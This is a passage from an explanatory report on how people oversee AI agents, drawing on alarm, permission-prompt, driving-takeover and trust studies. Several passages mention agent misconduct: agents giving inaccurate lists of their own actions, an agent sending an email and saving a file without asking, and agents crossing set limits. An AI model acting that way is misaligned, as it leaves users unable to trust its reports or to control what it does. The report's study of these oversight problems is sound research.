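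People may respond less to a signal because they have learned that it is usually wrong (the cry-wolf effect) or because it has been repeated without consequence (habituation). The two are easy to confuse, but Manzey and colleagues' design helps to separate them because the least reliable alarms were also less frequent. At the rates they chose, the system would give about 42 alarms per 100 containers when 10% of alarms were true and about 73 when 90% were true. Students ignored the less frequent alarms, so repetition alone can't explain the result.

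This difference matters for an agent because the two problems need different remedies. Varying how a prompt looks might help a user who no longer notices it, but it would do little for one who has correctly learned that 19 prompts in 20 don't matter.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

A designer can usually make a system ask less often by accepting that it will miss more dangers. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006, a technical report published as an article in 2007) compared the effects of needless alerts and missed dangers by giving 32 students two tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge, and pressed a key if its reading left a safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds and took some mental arithmetic to check.

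One group had no help with the gauge and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 periods without a fault. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a fault | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
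| Time to report a fault after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, and a higher value means better discrimination. Students with the false-alarm system did worse at the gauge than students with no alarm at all. They took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect system, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance, as the fourth group responded at once when their alarm sounded.

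False alarms also weakened reliance on silence, which Meyer's account doesn't predict. In the false-alarm group, silence was always correct, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their tracking error during silent periods was 243, well above the error in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm, so they were presumably looking at the gauge anyway. The group with misses had an error of 182, which was not statistically reliably different from the false-alarm group's.

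Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their results support this for the gauge, but not clearly for tracking. The effect of false alarms is also hard to separate from that of noise, since the third group heard 72 alarms and the fourth heard 8. Dixon and colleagues note that noise may have contributed. They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may start to see the whole system as unreliable. Faults occurred in half of all periods, which makes the experiment very different from a setting where danger occurs once in a hundred actions.

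Manzey and colleagues found no such crossover. Students relied on the green light when it was usually right, regardless of how many red lights had been false. But this isn't strong evidence against Dixon and colleagues, because the groups with the least reliable red lights also had the most reliable green lights. Good experience with green lights could have hidden a loss of confidence from false alarms. Manzey and colleagues say they didn't design their experiments to detect crossover effects. They also list Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among the studies that challenge Meyer's original view.

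If the crossover is real, needless requests could make the folder agent's user less willing to read each request, and could also make her keep glancing at the agent between requests when she should be working on her travel budget. The glancing would take away much of the benefit of delegating.

### When people can check an alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students inspect a container before deciding. An inspection took about 8 seconds, during which the students couldn't work on the orders, but it always gave the right answer.

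The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students inspected most of the flagged containers, and nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Students in that condition made the right decision about 98% of the alarms. As a result, they did less work on the other task. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment.

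A third experiment raised the time for an inspection to about 14 seconds, which made surprisingly little difference. The fourth kept the quick inspection but added another task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. With this extra task, students ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, students still inspected most of them.

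The students were more willing to risk sending a good container for rework than to risk letting a faulty one through, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted the 10% risk of needless rework, but when 10% were true, few accepted the same risk of missing a faulty container unless they were very busy. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the cover story about a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse, or that people prefer a mistake made by following an alarm to one made by ignoring it.

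With a permission prompt, that preference may lead people to approve actions they should reject. In the chemical plant, following the system meant acting on the alarm, but when an agent asks to delete something, following it means approving the deletion. This is an inference from the alarm experiments, which didn't use permission prompts.

### Needless alarms that make sense

*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007), a driving simulator study, gives the strongest reason to doubt that every needless request does harm. It distinguishes false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which the driver doesn't need but can understand. A warning about a parked car that is straightening up would be unnecessary if the driver can see that the car will stay out of her way.

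Researchers assigned 64 drivers to four groups of 16. One group had accurate collision warnings and one had none. Drivers in the other two groups heard 17 warnings in about 27 minutes of driving, only 5 of them for real hazards. In one of these groups, the 12 needless warnings accompanied visible events, such as a car briefly intruding into the lane. In the other, they came 100 metres before or after such events, with no apparent cause.

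Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the alarms, because the events on the road were themselves a reason to brake. The later hazards are a better test, since every group met the same ones. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked for these hazards more often than any other group, including the group with the accurate system. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. The groups didn't differ when one last car pulled out suddenly.

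Trust followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust in the accurate system at 3.3, the one with unnecessary alarms at 3.8 and the one with random alarms at 2.5. The first two ratings were reliably higher than the third. So a system could keep drivers' trust even when 71% of its warnings were needless, provided drivers could see what had triggered them.

In Lee and See's terms, both systems performed badly, but drivers could understand the process behind one of them. A prompt could help in the same way by saying, "This file belongs to someone on another team." Even if the user already knows that the file's owner has agreed to the deletion, she learns what the agent checks for. If the prompt only says "Allow deletion?", she can't learn this, and a run of such prompts will look as arbitrary as the random alarms.

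This finding has limits, because twelve needless warnings in half an hour is few compared with the hundreds a busy agent might produce. Lees and Lee expect that frequent unnecessary alarms may annoy people. Drivers in their study also braked harder for events that posed no threat. Someone who finds an agent's reasons persuasive might similarly refuse actions they should have allowed.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

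Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides large-scale figures on how people respond to an agent's requests. In the post, the AI company announced that an automated check would replace most of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Until then, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them.

Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for approval. Anthropic infers that many users were clicking through the prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe.

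The approval rate alone is weak evidence for reflexive clicking. In the example at the start of this section, a user who read every request perfectly would approve 95% of them, because 95% are harmless. If a careful user would refuse fewer than 3% of Claude Code's prompts, an approval rate of 97% might even be too low. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic as having reported an earlier rate of 93%, which is weak evidence for the same reason. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people had become less careful, or that the agent had started to propose fewer bad commands.

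The comparison with plans is more informative, but inattention isn't the only possible explanation. A user may reject a safe plan because she would like the work done differently. She can also judge a plan well because she knows what she wants, whereas a line of code that deletes temporary files may be much harder for her to assess. Plans are like the containers that Manzey's students could inspect, and many commands are like the ones they couldn't.

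Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether people notice danger. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

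With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer on a real project. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a developer who has used an agent safely for months may have stopped reading prompts. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for its own replacement for prompts.

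The fall from 17% to 5% may well reflect habituation, but the post doesn't report whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who saw that prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early. For instance, someone who approves everything in a second will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them, so the late group could contain more fast clickers. Its refusal rate would then be lower even if nobody's attention had faded during the session. The post also doesn't give the number of testers in each group, so it's unclear how precise the 5% is.

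The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for the smaller part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen relatively few prompts. Rest breaks or a new session after every 20 prompts would at best bring people back to that level. Some testers may have brought a habit from other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may have thought it could do little harm in a test environment.

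As a rough illustration, if the 13.6% applied to the agent that asks about 9.5 of every 10 dangerous actions, its user would stop about 1.3 of them and approve the other 8.2. The user would then be stopping about 13% of all dangerous actions, but a designer who counted only the requests would think that 95% were under human control.

### What independent studies add

Research from outside Anthropic supports some of these claims, particularly that prompts tell people too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, automatic approval let the action through, and some users had turned this on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, including a few of the same reports.

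One such prompt required the user to approve "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive user couldn't tell from the prompt whether the command was safe. Reports of this kind show that reviews can fail for reasons other than inattention, but they can't show how often prompts fail, because people seldom report the times when nothing went wrong.

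*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of how agents ask for approval. The most informative requests preview changes to a file or summarize a plan. The most common prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information. Users who see such a prompt are in the same position as Manzey's first group of students, who couldn't check the alarm and often ended up treating every alarm alike.

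According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, users may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, rather than because they trust the agent more. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that users can save their attention for irreversible actions.

Privacy notices and consent requests provide similar but less direct evidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden, and that tired users may pay less attention to further consent requests. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's result is limited to coding or to its own product. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because people usually see privacy notices while trying to reach something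 else, and the notices rarely concern damage to their own work.

More informative prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies actions that are harmless individually but can cause harm in combination. For example, the folder agent might move some contracts into a new folder and later create a public link to that folder. A user who approved each step separately could publish the contracts without realising it. The researchers built a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows what the proposed action would do in combination with earlier ones. People made fewer unsafe approvals, understood the situation better and decided faster with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals, but the faster decisions suggest that a more informative prompt needn't take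 longer to read.

### Asking less often and missing more

An agent that asks less often will usually miss more dangerous actions, but it may still leave its user better protected. Suppose the agent in the example now sends requests for 2% of harmless actions and only 80% of dangerous ones. The user sees about 28 requests per 1,000 actions instead of 207.5, and 29% of them concern dangerous actions.

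If she previously stopped 13.6% of the dangerous actions she saw, she prevented 1.3 out of 10. She now sees only 8 of the 10, so she has to stop about 16% of those to prevent as many. If she stopped half of them, she would prevent 4.

Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment gives some reason to expect this kind of improvement. Their busiest students ignored most alarms when 10% were true but inspected most when 30% were. But the students could always get a correct answer by inspecting, while a user looking at an obscure command can't. Asking her less often would help much less if she still couldn't understand the remaining requests.

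The stricter agent also takes 2 dangerous actions per 1,000 without asking, compared with 0.5 before. That may be acceptable for steps the user can reverse, but the agent should still ask before every permanent deletion.

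## What happens when a system hands control back?

When the folder agent finds a damaged archive that it can't open, it has to hand the job back to the user. Researchers have studied handbacks most closely in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. The person in the car may have only a few seconds to get ready to drive, and may be reading when the request comes.

SAE, an engineering standards body, has a scale of driving automation that sets out what the driver should be doing at each level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

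### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a level 3 car is on a motorway while its driver plays a game on a tablet. The car detects that the lane markings end ahead, which it can't handle. It sounds a tone and shows a symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks up at the road, works out what is happening and decides what to do. She also has to put the tablet down and move her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. Then she steers or brakes.

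After a takeover request, the time budget is how long the car has until it reaches its limit, and the takeover time is how long the driver takes to make a first deliberate action. Researchers usually count an action as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

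Those thresholds record when the driver acted, but she may have acted before she understood the situation. She still has to deal with the hazard and settle back into driving, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls stabilization. That paper cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision, yet the usual measure would count them as having taken over.

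### Why people get the hardest moments

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't think how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The process probably needs unusual actions when the system hands back control, so the operator should be more skilled than average.

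The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used this time to build up predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than to memorise readings. Someone who has to take over at once can act only on minimal information.

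Having operators watch more closely isn't a realistic remedy. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's research and reports no new experiment. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation* reviewed cases from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the problems she described remained. Driving experiments can test part of her argument by comparing people who have been driving with people who suddenly have to start.

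### Five seconds or seven?

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator that moved like a real car. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they didn't need to watch the road unless it signalled them to take over.

After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident blocking the lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds (about 167 or 233 metres) before the car would reach the accident. The driver could stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but she had to check her mirrors and blind spot to know that. Another group encountered the same accident while driving manually, without a warning tone.

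| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after a request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after a request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after a request | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The last two rows cover braking and swerving as well as speeding up, and high values mean the car came closer to losing grip on the road. Drivers with the longer warning used about half the extra time before acting and the rest for the manoeuvre. With the shorter warning, three drivers either stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

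Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less warning react faster but generally worse. Their data support the claim about speed better than the claim about quality. Drivers with the 5-second warning checked their mirrors and blind spots less often, but the difference in acceleration between the two warning times could easily have arisen by chance. The comparison included only 28 drivers, after the researchers excluded four who had noticed the accident early.

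The comparison with driving by hand is stronger, even though only 13 people drove by hand. Drivers who had been using the tablet produced two to three times as much acceleration as they did, and the differences were statistically reliable. Even tablet users with 7 seconds of warning drove more roughly than people who had been driving all along and had only 5 seconds, so the extra time didn't make up for having lost track of the road, as Bainbridge would predict. Few drivers in either tablet group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

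### What makes drivers slower

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To explain this variation, they looked at studies that had changed one factor while holding the others constant.

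| Situation | Added to the average takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s | Statistically reliable |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s | Statistically reliable |
| First takeover rather than second | 1.00 s | Statistically reliable |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s | Statistically reliable |
| Request shown only visually, without sound or vibration | 1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
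| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Request the driver couldn't anticipate | 0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |

The effect of practice fits Bainbridge's argument, though it shows only that people respond faster the second time, not that they drive better. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people more than once, many experiments may underestimate how long a real driver would take to respond. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year is more like a participant on the first trial.

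More surprisingly, mentally demanding tasks didn't reliably slow drivers down. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request. If so, takeover time depends largely on how far drivers have to move their hands. A driver thinking hard about a work problem may grab the wheel as fast as anyone else, but with less awareness of what is around her.

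A slow takeover isn't necessarily bad, because drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats. The fastest responses tend to come in emergencies, when people often brake or steer too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond as fast as possible.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Most experiments have staged emergencies, but many handbacks will be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure while they were either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. They took longer than drivers in earlier studies, and those who were reading were slower and more variable than those monitoring. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson,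 Petermeijer and colleagues, reports a typical difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds between takeovers with and without time pressure, depending on how absorbed the driver is in another task.

Individual takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers want designers to plan for this whole range instead of the average. Suppose nine drivers in ten need 3 seconds to take control and the tenth needs 12. Allowing 7 seconds would give drivers well over the average of 3.9, but the tenth would still be 5 seconds too late.

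However, the slowest driver in a study without time pressure may have seen no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton's results show how long people take when nothing forces them to be quick, which is longer than they need. In studies of emergencies, by contrast, the reported averages are too low because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they leave out drivers who never responded.

Liang and colleagues reviewed studies that recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. They suggest that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need to take over in the situation, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. From the published recommendations, they calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. More than two-thirds of the warning would therefore be for the manoeuvre, after the driver has taken over.

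They also think that a warning can come too early. A driver who looks up and sees an ordinary stretch of road may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. They hypothesize an inverted U, in which results improve as warning time increases and then slowly decline, and they call for experiments to test this. They expect the decline to come mostly from inefficiency and annoyance, so it isn't a strong reason to give drivers less warning.

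Some cars give drivers far too little warning before handing back control. In tests of real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that two cars about to drift out of their lane requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand, about a fifth of the average takeover time. Only a driver already watching the road could have prevented the drift.

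### How takeovers affect trust

A takeover request shows the driver that the car has limits, so it might damage her trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives. It distinguished takeovers at limits the designers knew about from malfunctions, in which the car suddenly fails at something it should be able to do.

In the first study, 31 people recruited at Ulm University played a game on a tablet while the car drove. All received two takeover requests, and one group also experienced a malfunction between the two. Trust rose gradually while the car drove without problems. It fell after a takeover and after a malfunction, but recovered both times as the car continued to drive well.

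*Trust in automation before and after the experience of take-over* found that drivers who went through three takeovers reported more trust at the end than at the start. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both are consistent with trust that falls briefly at each takeover and rises over the whole drive. A questionnaire before and after the drive can't detect a dip that has already passed. However, the drivers also rated the car's safety benefit lower afterwards.

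A full recovery of trust may not be a good thing. An hour of smooth driving doesn't show that the car can now cope with missing lane markings. In Lee and See's terms, the driver's trust should become more specific, falling where markings are poor and staying the same elsewhere. Researchers can't tell from a single trust score whether this happened. But Kraus and colleagues suggest that drivers can learn something useful about the system even from a malfunction, and that this can relieve some of their worries, so they may have good reason to trust it again.

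In the second study, Kraus and colleagues told some drivers about malfunctions before they set off. These drivers showed no temporary loss of trust when a malfunction occurred. The researchers had predicted this because people tend to expect automation to be nearly perfect, and a failure reduces trust less if it doesn't contradict their expectations.

The preparation was meant both to explain why malfunctions happen and to let drivers experience the safe mode that follows one, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation alone would be enough. Experiencing a safe stop might matter more than reading about one. Kraus and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler in which what people heard beforehand about a car's trustworthiness affected how much they trusted it while using it. A manufacturer that exaggerated its car's abilities might therefore lead drivers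 to trust it too much.

Every takeover in these studies had a real cause, so the studies don't show how trust would change if a car kept handing back control on roads it could have managed. The alarm experiments give reason to expect a worse effect on trust.

### What if nobody responds?

A driver asked to take over may be asleep or ill, or may not notice the request. For industrial plants, Bainbridge based the response on how quickly a failure develops and what it costs to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic, however expensive that is. She wrote that nobody should build a plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

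UN Regulation No. 157 sets international rules for automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down with its hazard lights on and stops unless the driver takes over. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately after a severe failure.

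Ten seconds is long enough for most of the drivers in these experiments, but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's. With a fallback, a designer doesn't have to find a warning period that suits everyone, because if a driver needs 15 seconds, the car slows down instead of crashing. But the fallback is only the least dangerous option left, since a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard. Gold and colleagues criticised unnecessary braking in their experiment because it endangers the vehicles behind.

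*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies in which drivers in certain situations could hardly ever regain stable control. The researchers in both studies recommended that the car stop by itself in such cases, without issuing a takeover request. A handback is useful only if the person can do better than an automatic fallback like this in the time available.

### Handing back a software task

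*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that Bainbridge's argument also applies to AI agents. Suppose the folder agent has been working for an hour when it reaches the damaged archive. The user has gone back to her travel budget and doesn't know what state the folder is in. Turning to the archive involves more than the resumption lag she would have with her own earlier work, because the agent did this work and she never knew the details.

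The user has less to go on than the driver, who can learn a lot by looking through the windscreen. A damaged archive looks much the same whether or not the agent has already tried to repair it, so the user has to depend on the agent's account. Zhou and colleagues found that agents' lists of their own actions were often wrong.

A short summary would probably help the user more than a full log, since Bainbridge's skilled operators worked from predictions and decisions rather than raw data. The agent could write: "I couldn't open the 2023 contracts archive. I tried to repair a copy, and the original is unchanged. Everything else is sorted. The colleague who made the archive may have another copy." This tells the user what she can safely do next. A link to the original file would let her check the most important claim, that the file is unchanged.

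It is better for the agent to announce a handback early, as with a question, and it can do this by testing every archive before it starts sorting. Early notice is less risky here than in a car because the user can read the message when it suits her and see the evidence for herself. She may still forget it an hour later, so the agent should repeat the message when it hands the archive back.

The agent also needs something safe to do if she never answers. Usually it can leave the archive alone, finish the work that doesn't depend on it and record what remains. This is Bainbridge's shutdown that is simple and loses little, and it is available far more often in software than on a motorway. But if the agent has moved only half of a set of linked spreadsheets, stopping at once could leave colleagues with broken links, so it should complete or reverse that batch before it waits. It should never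 treat silence as permission to delete a file, just as a driver's silence doesn't show that she is ready to drive.

The response times from the driving experiments don't apply to agents. A driver is already in her seat, and her slowest step may be moving her hands. An agent's user could be in a meeting or on holiday, and once she replies, she will spend most of her time understanding the problem. It might be sensible for the agent to wait a day and then contact someone else, which a car can't do.

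A damaged archive doesn't put anyone in physical danger. A countdown or an urgent tone would add time pressure that the task doesn't create, and people under pressure in the driving studies often checked less before they acted. If there is a real deadline, such as an audit that afternoon, the agent should state it and say what it will do if the deadline passes.

Practice is harder to provide. A user who has delegated her filing for a year may no longer remember how the folders are organised, so even a good summary won't mean much to her. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. For most office work, such practice would waste time, since the user can relearn the system when she needs it. It makes more sense for work that someone would have to take over at short notice, such as running the payroll on the day salaries are due.

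## Do people trust an agent more when it asks before acting?

Drivers trusted an automated car less for a while after it handed back control. The folder agent's user could also trust it less after it asks about the spreadsheet, since a more capable agent might not need to ask. But she could trust it more for leaving the decision to a person, and the same question could have both effects.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

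In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness in three respects. Ability is skill at the task. Benevolence is concern for the person doing the trusting, beyond self-interest. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. The model was about people in organisations. An agent may have no concern for anyone, but its user can still judge whether it works in her interest and keeps to limits she agrees with.

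*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) applies this split to AI agents. The quality of an agent's work affects how people judge its ability, and whether it stays within what the user authorised affects how they judge its integrity. A pause can therefore make an agent seem less able but raise people's view of its integrity, much as it can affect Lee and See's performance and process in opposite ways.

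If the agent had deleted the spreadsheet and the colleague hadn't minded, the reverse might happen. The agent would have finished sooner and guessed correctly, but the user would have learned that it deletes other people's files without permission. Benevolence is harder to predict, because the user could take a question as a sign of care or as a way of making her responsible for what happens to the file.

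A single trust score can't separate judgments of an agent's ability from judgments of its integrity. If a pause lowers people's ratings of ability as much as it raises their ratings of integrity, the score won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the pause had no effect.

### Four levels of initiative

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, define four levels of initiative for a digital assistant. (This is Matthias Kraus, not the Kraus who studied takeovers.) At the lowest level, "none", the folder agent would wait until the user asked for help. With a "notification", it would mention that it had found something and leave her to ask what it could do. With a "suggestion", the only level that counts as a confirmation, it would offer to archive the duplicates and wait for a yes or no. With an "intervention", it would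 archive them without asking.

In *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tried these levels on a household robot called Kurt. People watched videos of six domestic situations, filmed from the user's point of view. Each exchange ended with a question from the robot, and the viewer's choice of reply determined the next video. For example, viewers could either ignore Kurt or have it collect the rubbish. Some versions of Kurt kept to one level of initiative, while another adjusted its level to what a user would expect in the situation.

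Viewers found the adaptive robot more competent and reliable than one that didn't adapt. A robot that moves between these levels presumably asks in some situations and acts in others, so asking doesn't seem to make a robot look incompetent when people expect it to ask. But the study compared adapting with not adapting, so we can't tell how much any one question helped or harmed. Kraus and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman, in which people trusted a robot more when its autonomy varied with the difficulty of the task.

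*Does It Affect You?* (2022) used the same levels for a robot tutor and measured trust before and after the session. Trust rose reliably among the ten learners whose robot made suggestions, and the paper concludes that every level except intervention helped build trust. This is weak evidence that asking is better than acting, because trust did not differ reliably between the levels, and a significant rise in one group of ten doesn't show that this group differs from the others. Average trust was almost the same for a robot that only answered requests (5.80) as for one that gave notifications (5.70).

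Asking people what they like may not matter much either. *A Comparison of Explicit and Implicit Proactive Dialogue Strategies for Conversational Recommendation* (2020) compared recommendations based on preferences users had stated with recommendations based on information the system had gathered itself, and found no significant difference in how people responded to the system.

These assistants and robots all offered help. Kurt, for example, offers to collect the rubbish, which he can evidently do. The folder agent asks about the spreadsheet because it can't settle the question alone, and needing help may make it seem less capable than offering help would. Experiments with offers can't test this.

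### An email sent without asking

Pochampally and colleagues studied an agent that acted without asking. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

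| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline among mixed documents | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

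Trust was reliably lower for the email than for three of the other four tasks, and the wish for approval was reliably higher than for all four. High stakes don't seem to explain this, because people wanted approval less for the assignment, even though handing in the wrong file could lose a student marks. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people trusted the agent less with the email because it was irreversible and another person would see it.

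A simpler explanation is that for the assignment and the internships, the agent only gave advice, which the student could check or ignore, whereas it sent the email itself. The agent also acted in the schedule task, where it saved a file in the student's folder without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised by the file, but average trust was still 3.85. This suggests that people minded an action less if it was private and easy to undo. However, the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge. Separating the explanations would take an experiment that varied reversibility and visibility independently.

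Some of the lost trust may also reflect doubts about the agent's ability, because students rated the email the least successful of the five results. The tasks always came in the same order, with the email second, so it was the first time each student saw the agent do something that affected another person.

### Regret when the work was good

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it well, but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. They contrast this with two older problems. In a trust violation, the system gets something wrong. In an automation surprise, which Sarter and Woods described in aviation, the system does something correct that confuses its operators. Better work would prevent trust violations, and better explanations would prevent automation surprises. To prevent delegation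 regret, the agent has to give the user a chance to refuse before it acts.

It is debatable whether the email was unauthorised, because the task was to have the agent write and send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but argued that it should still have waited for a person to review it. This position is fairly consistent, because the student gave the instruction before the email existed and so hadn't approved its wording. Nobody doubted who had the authority to decide; the student wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before sending.

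The evidence that students regretted the results is weaker than the evidence that they wanted to be asked. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a concern, but they were answering a survey question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which prompted them to name risks. A person can see a risk without regretting the result. One student thought it might be risky to have the agent send an email unchecked, but praised the email in the same sentence.

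The agent did not ask before sending the email in any condition, so the study does not show that asking would have raised trust. It shows only that people who had seen an agent send an email without asking wished it had asked. If the students had doubts about the writing, a preview might even have drawn attention to its faults. Pochampally and colleagues propose a further experiment that would vary the amount of confirmation between groups.

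### An agent that crosses a limit and succeeds

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that stops at a limit with one that crosses it and gets a good result. The 30 participants, students and professionals familiar with language models, read about agents at work and answered as if they were the user.

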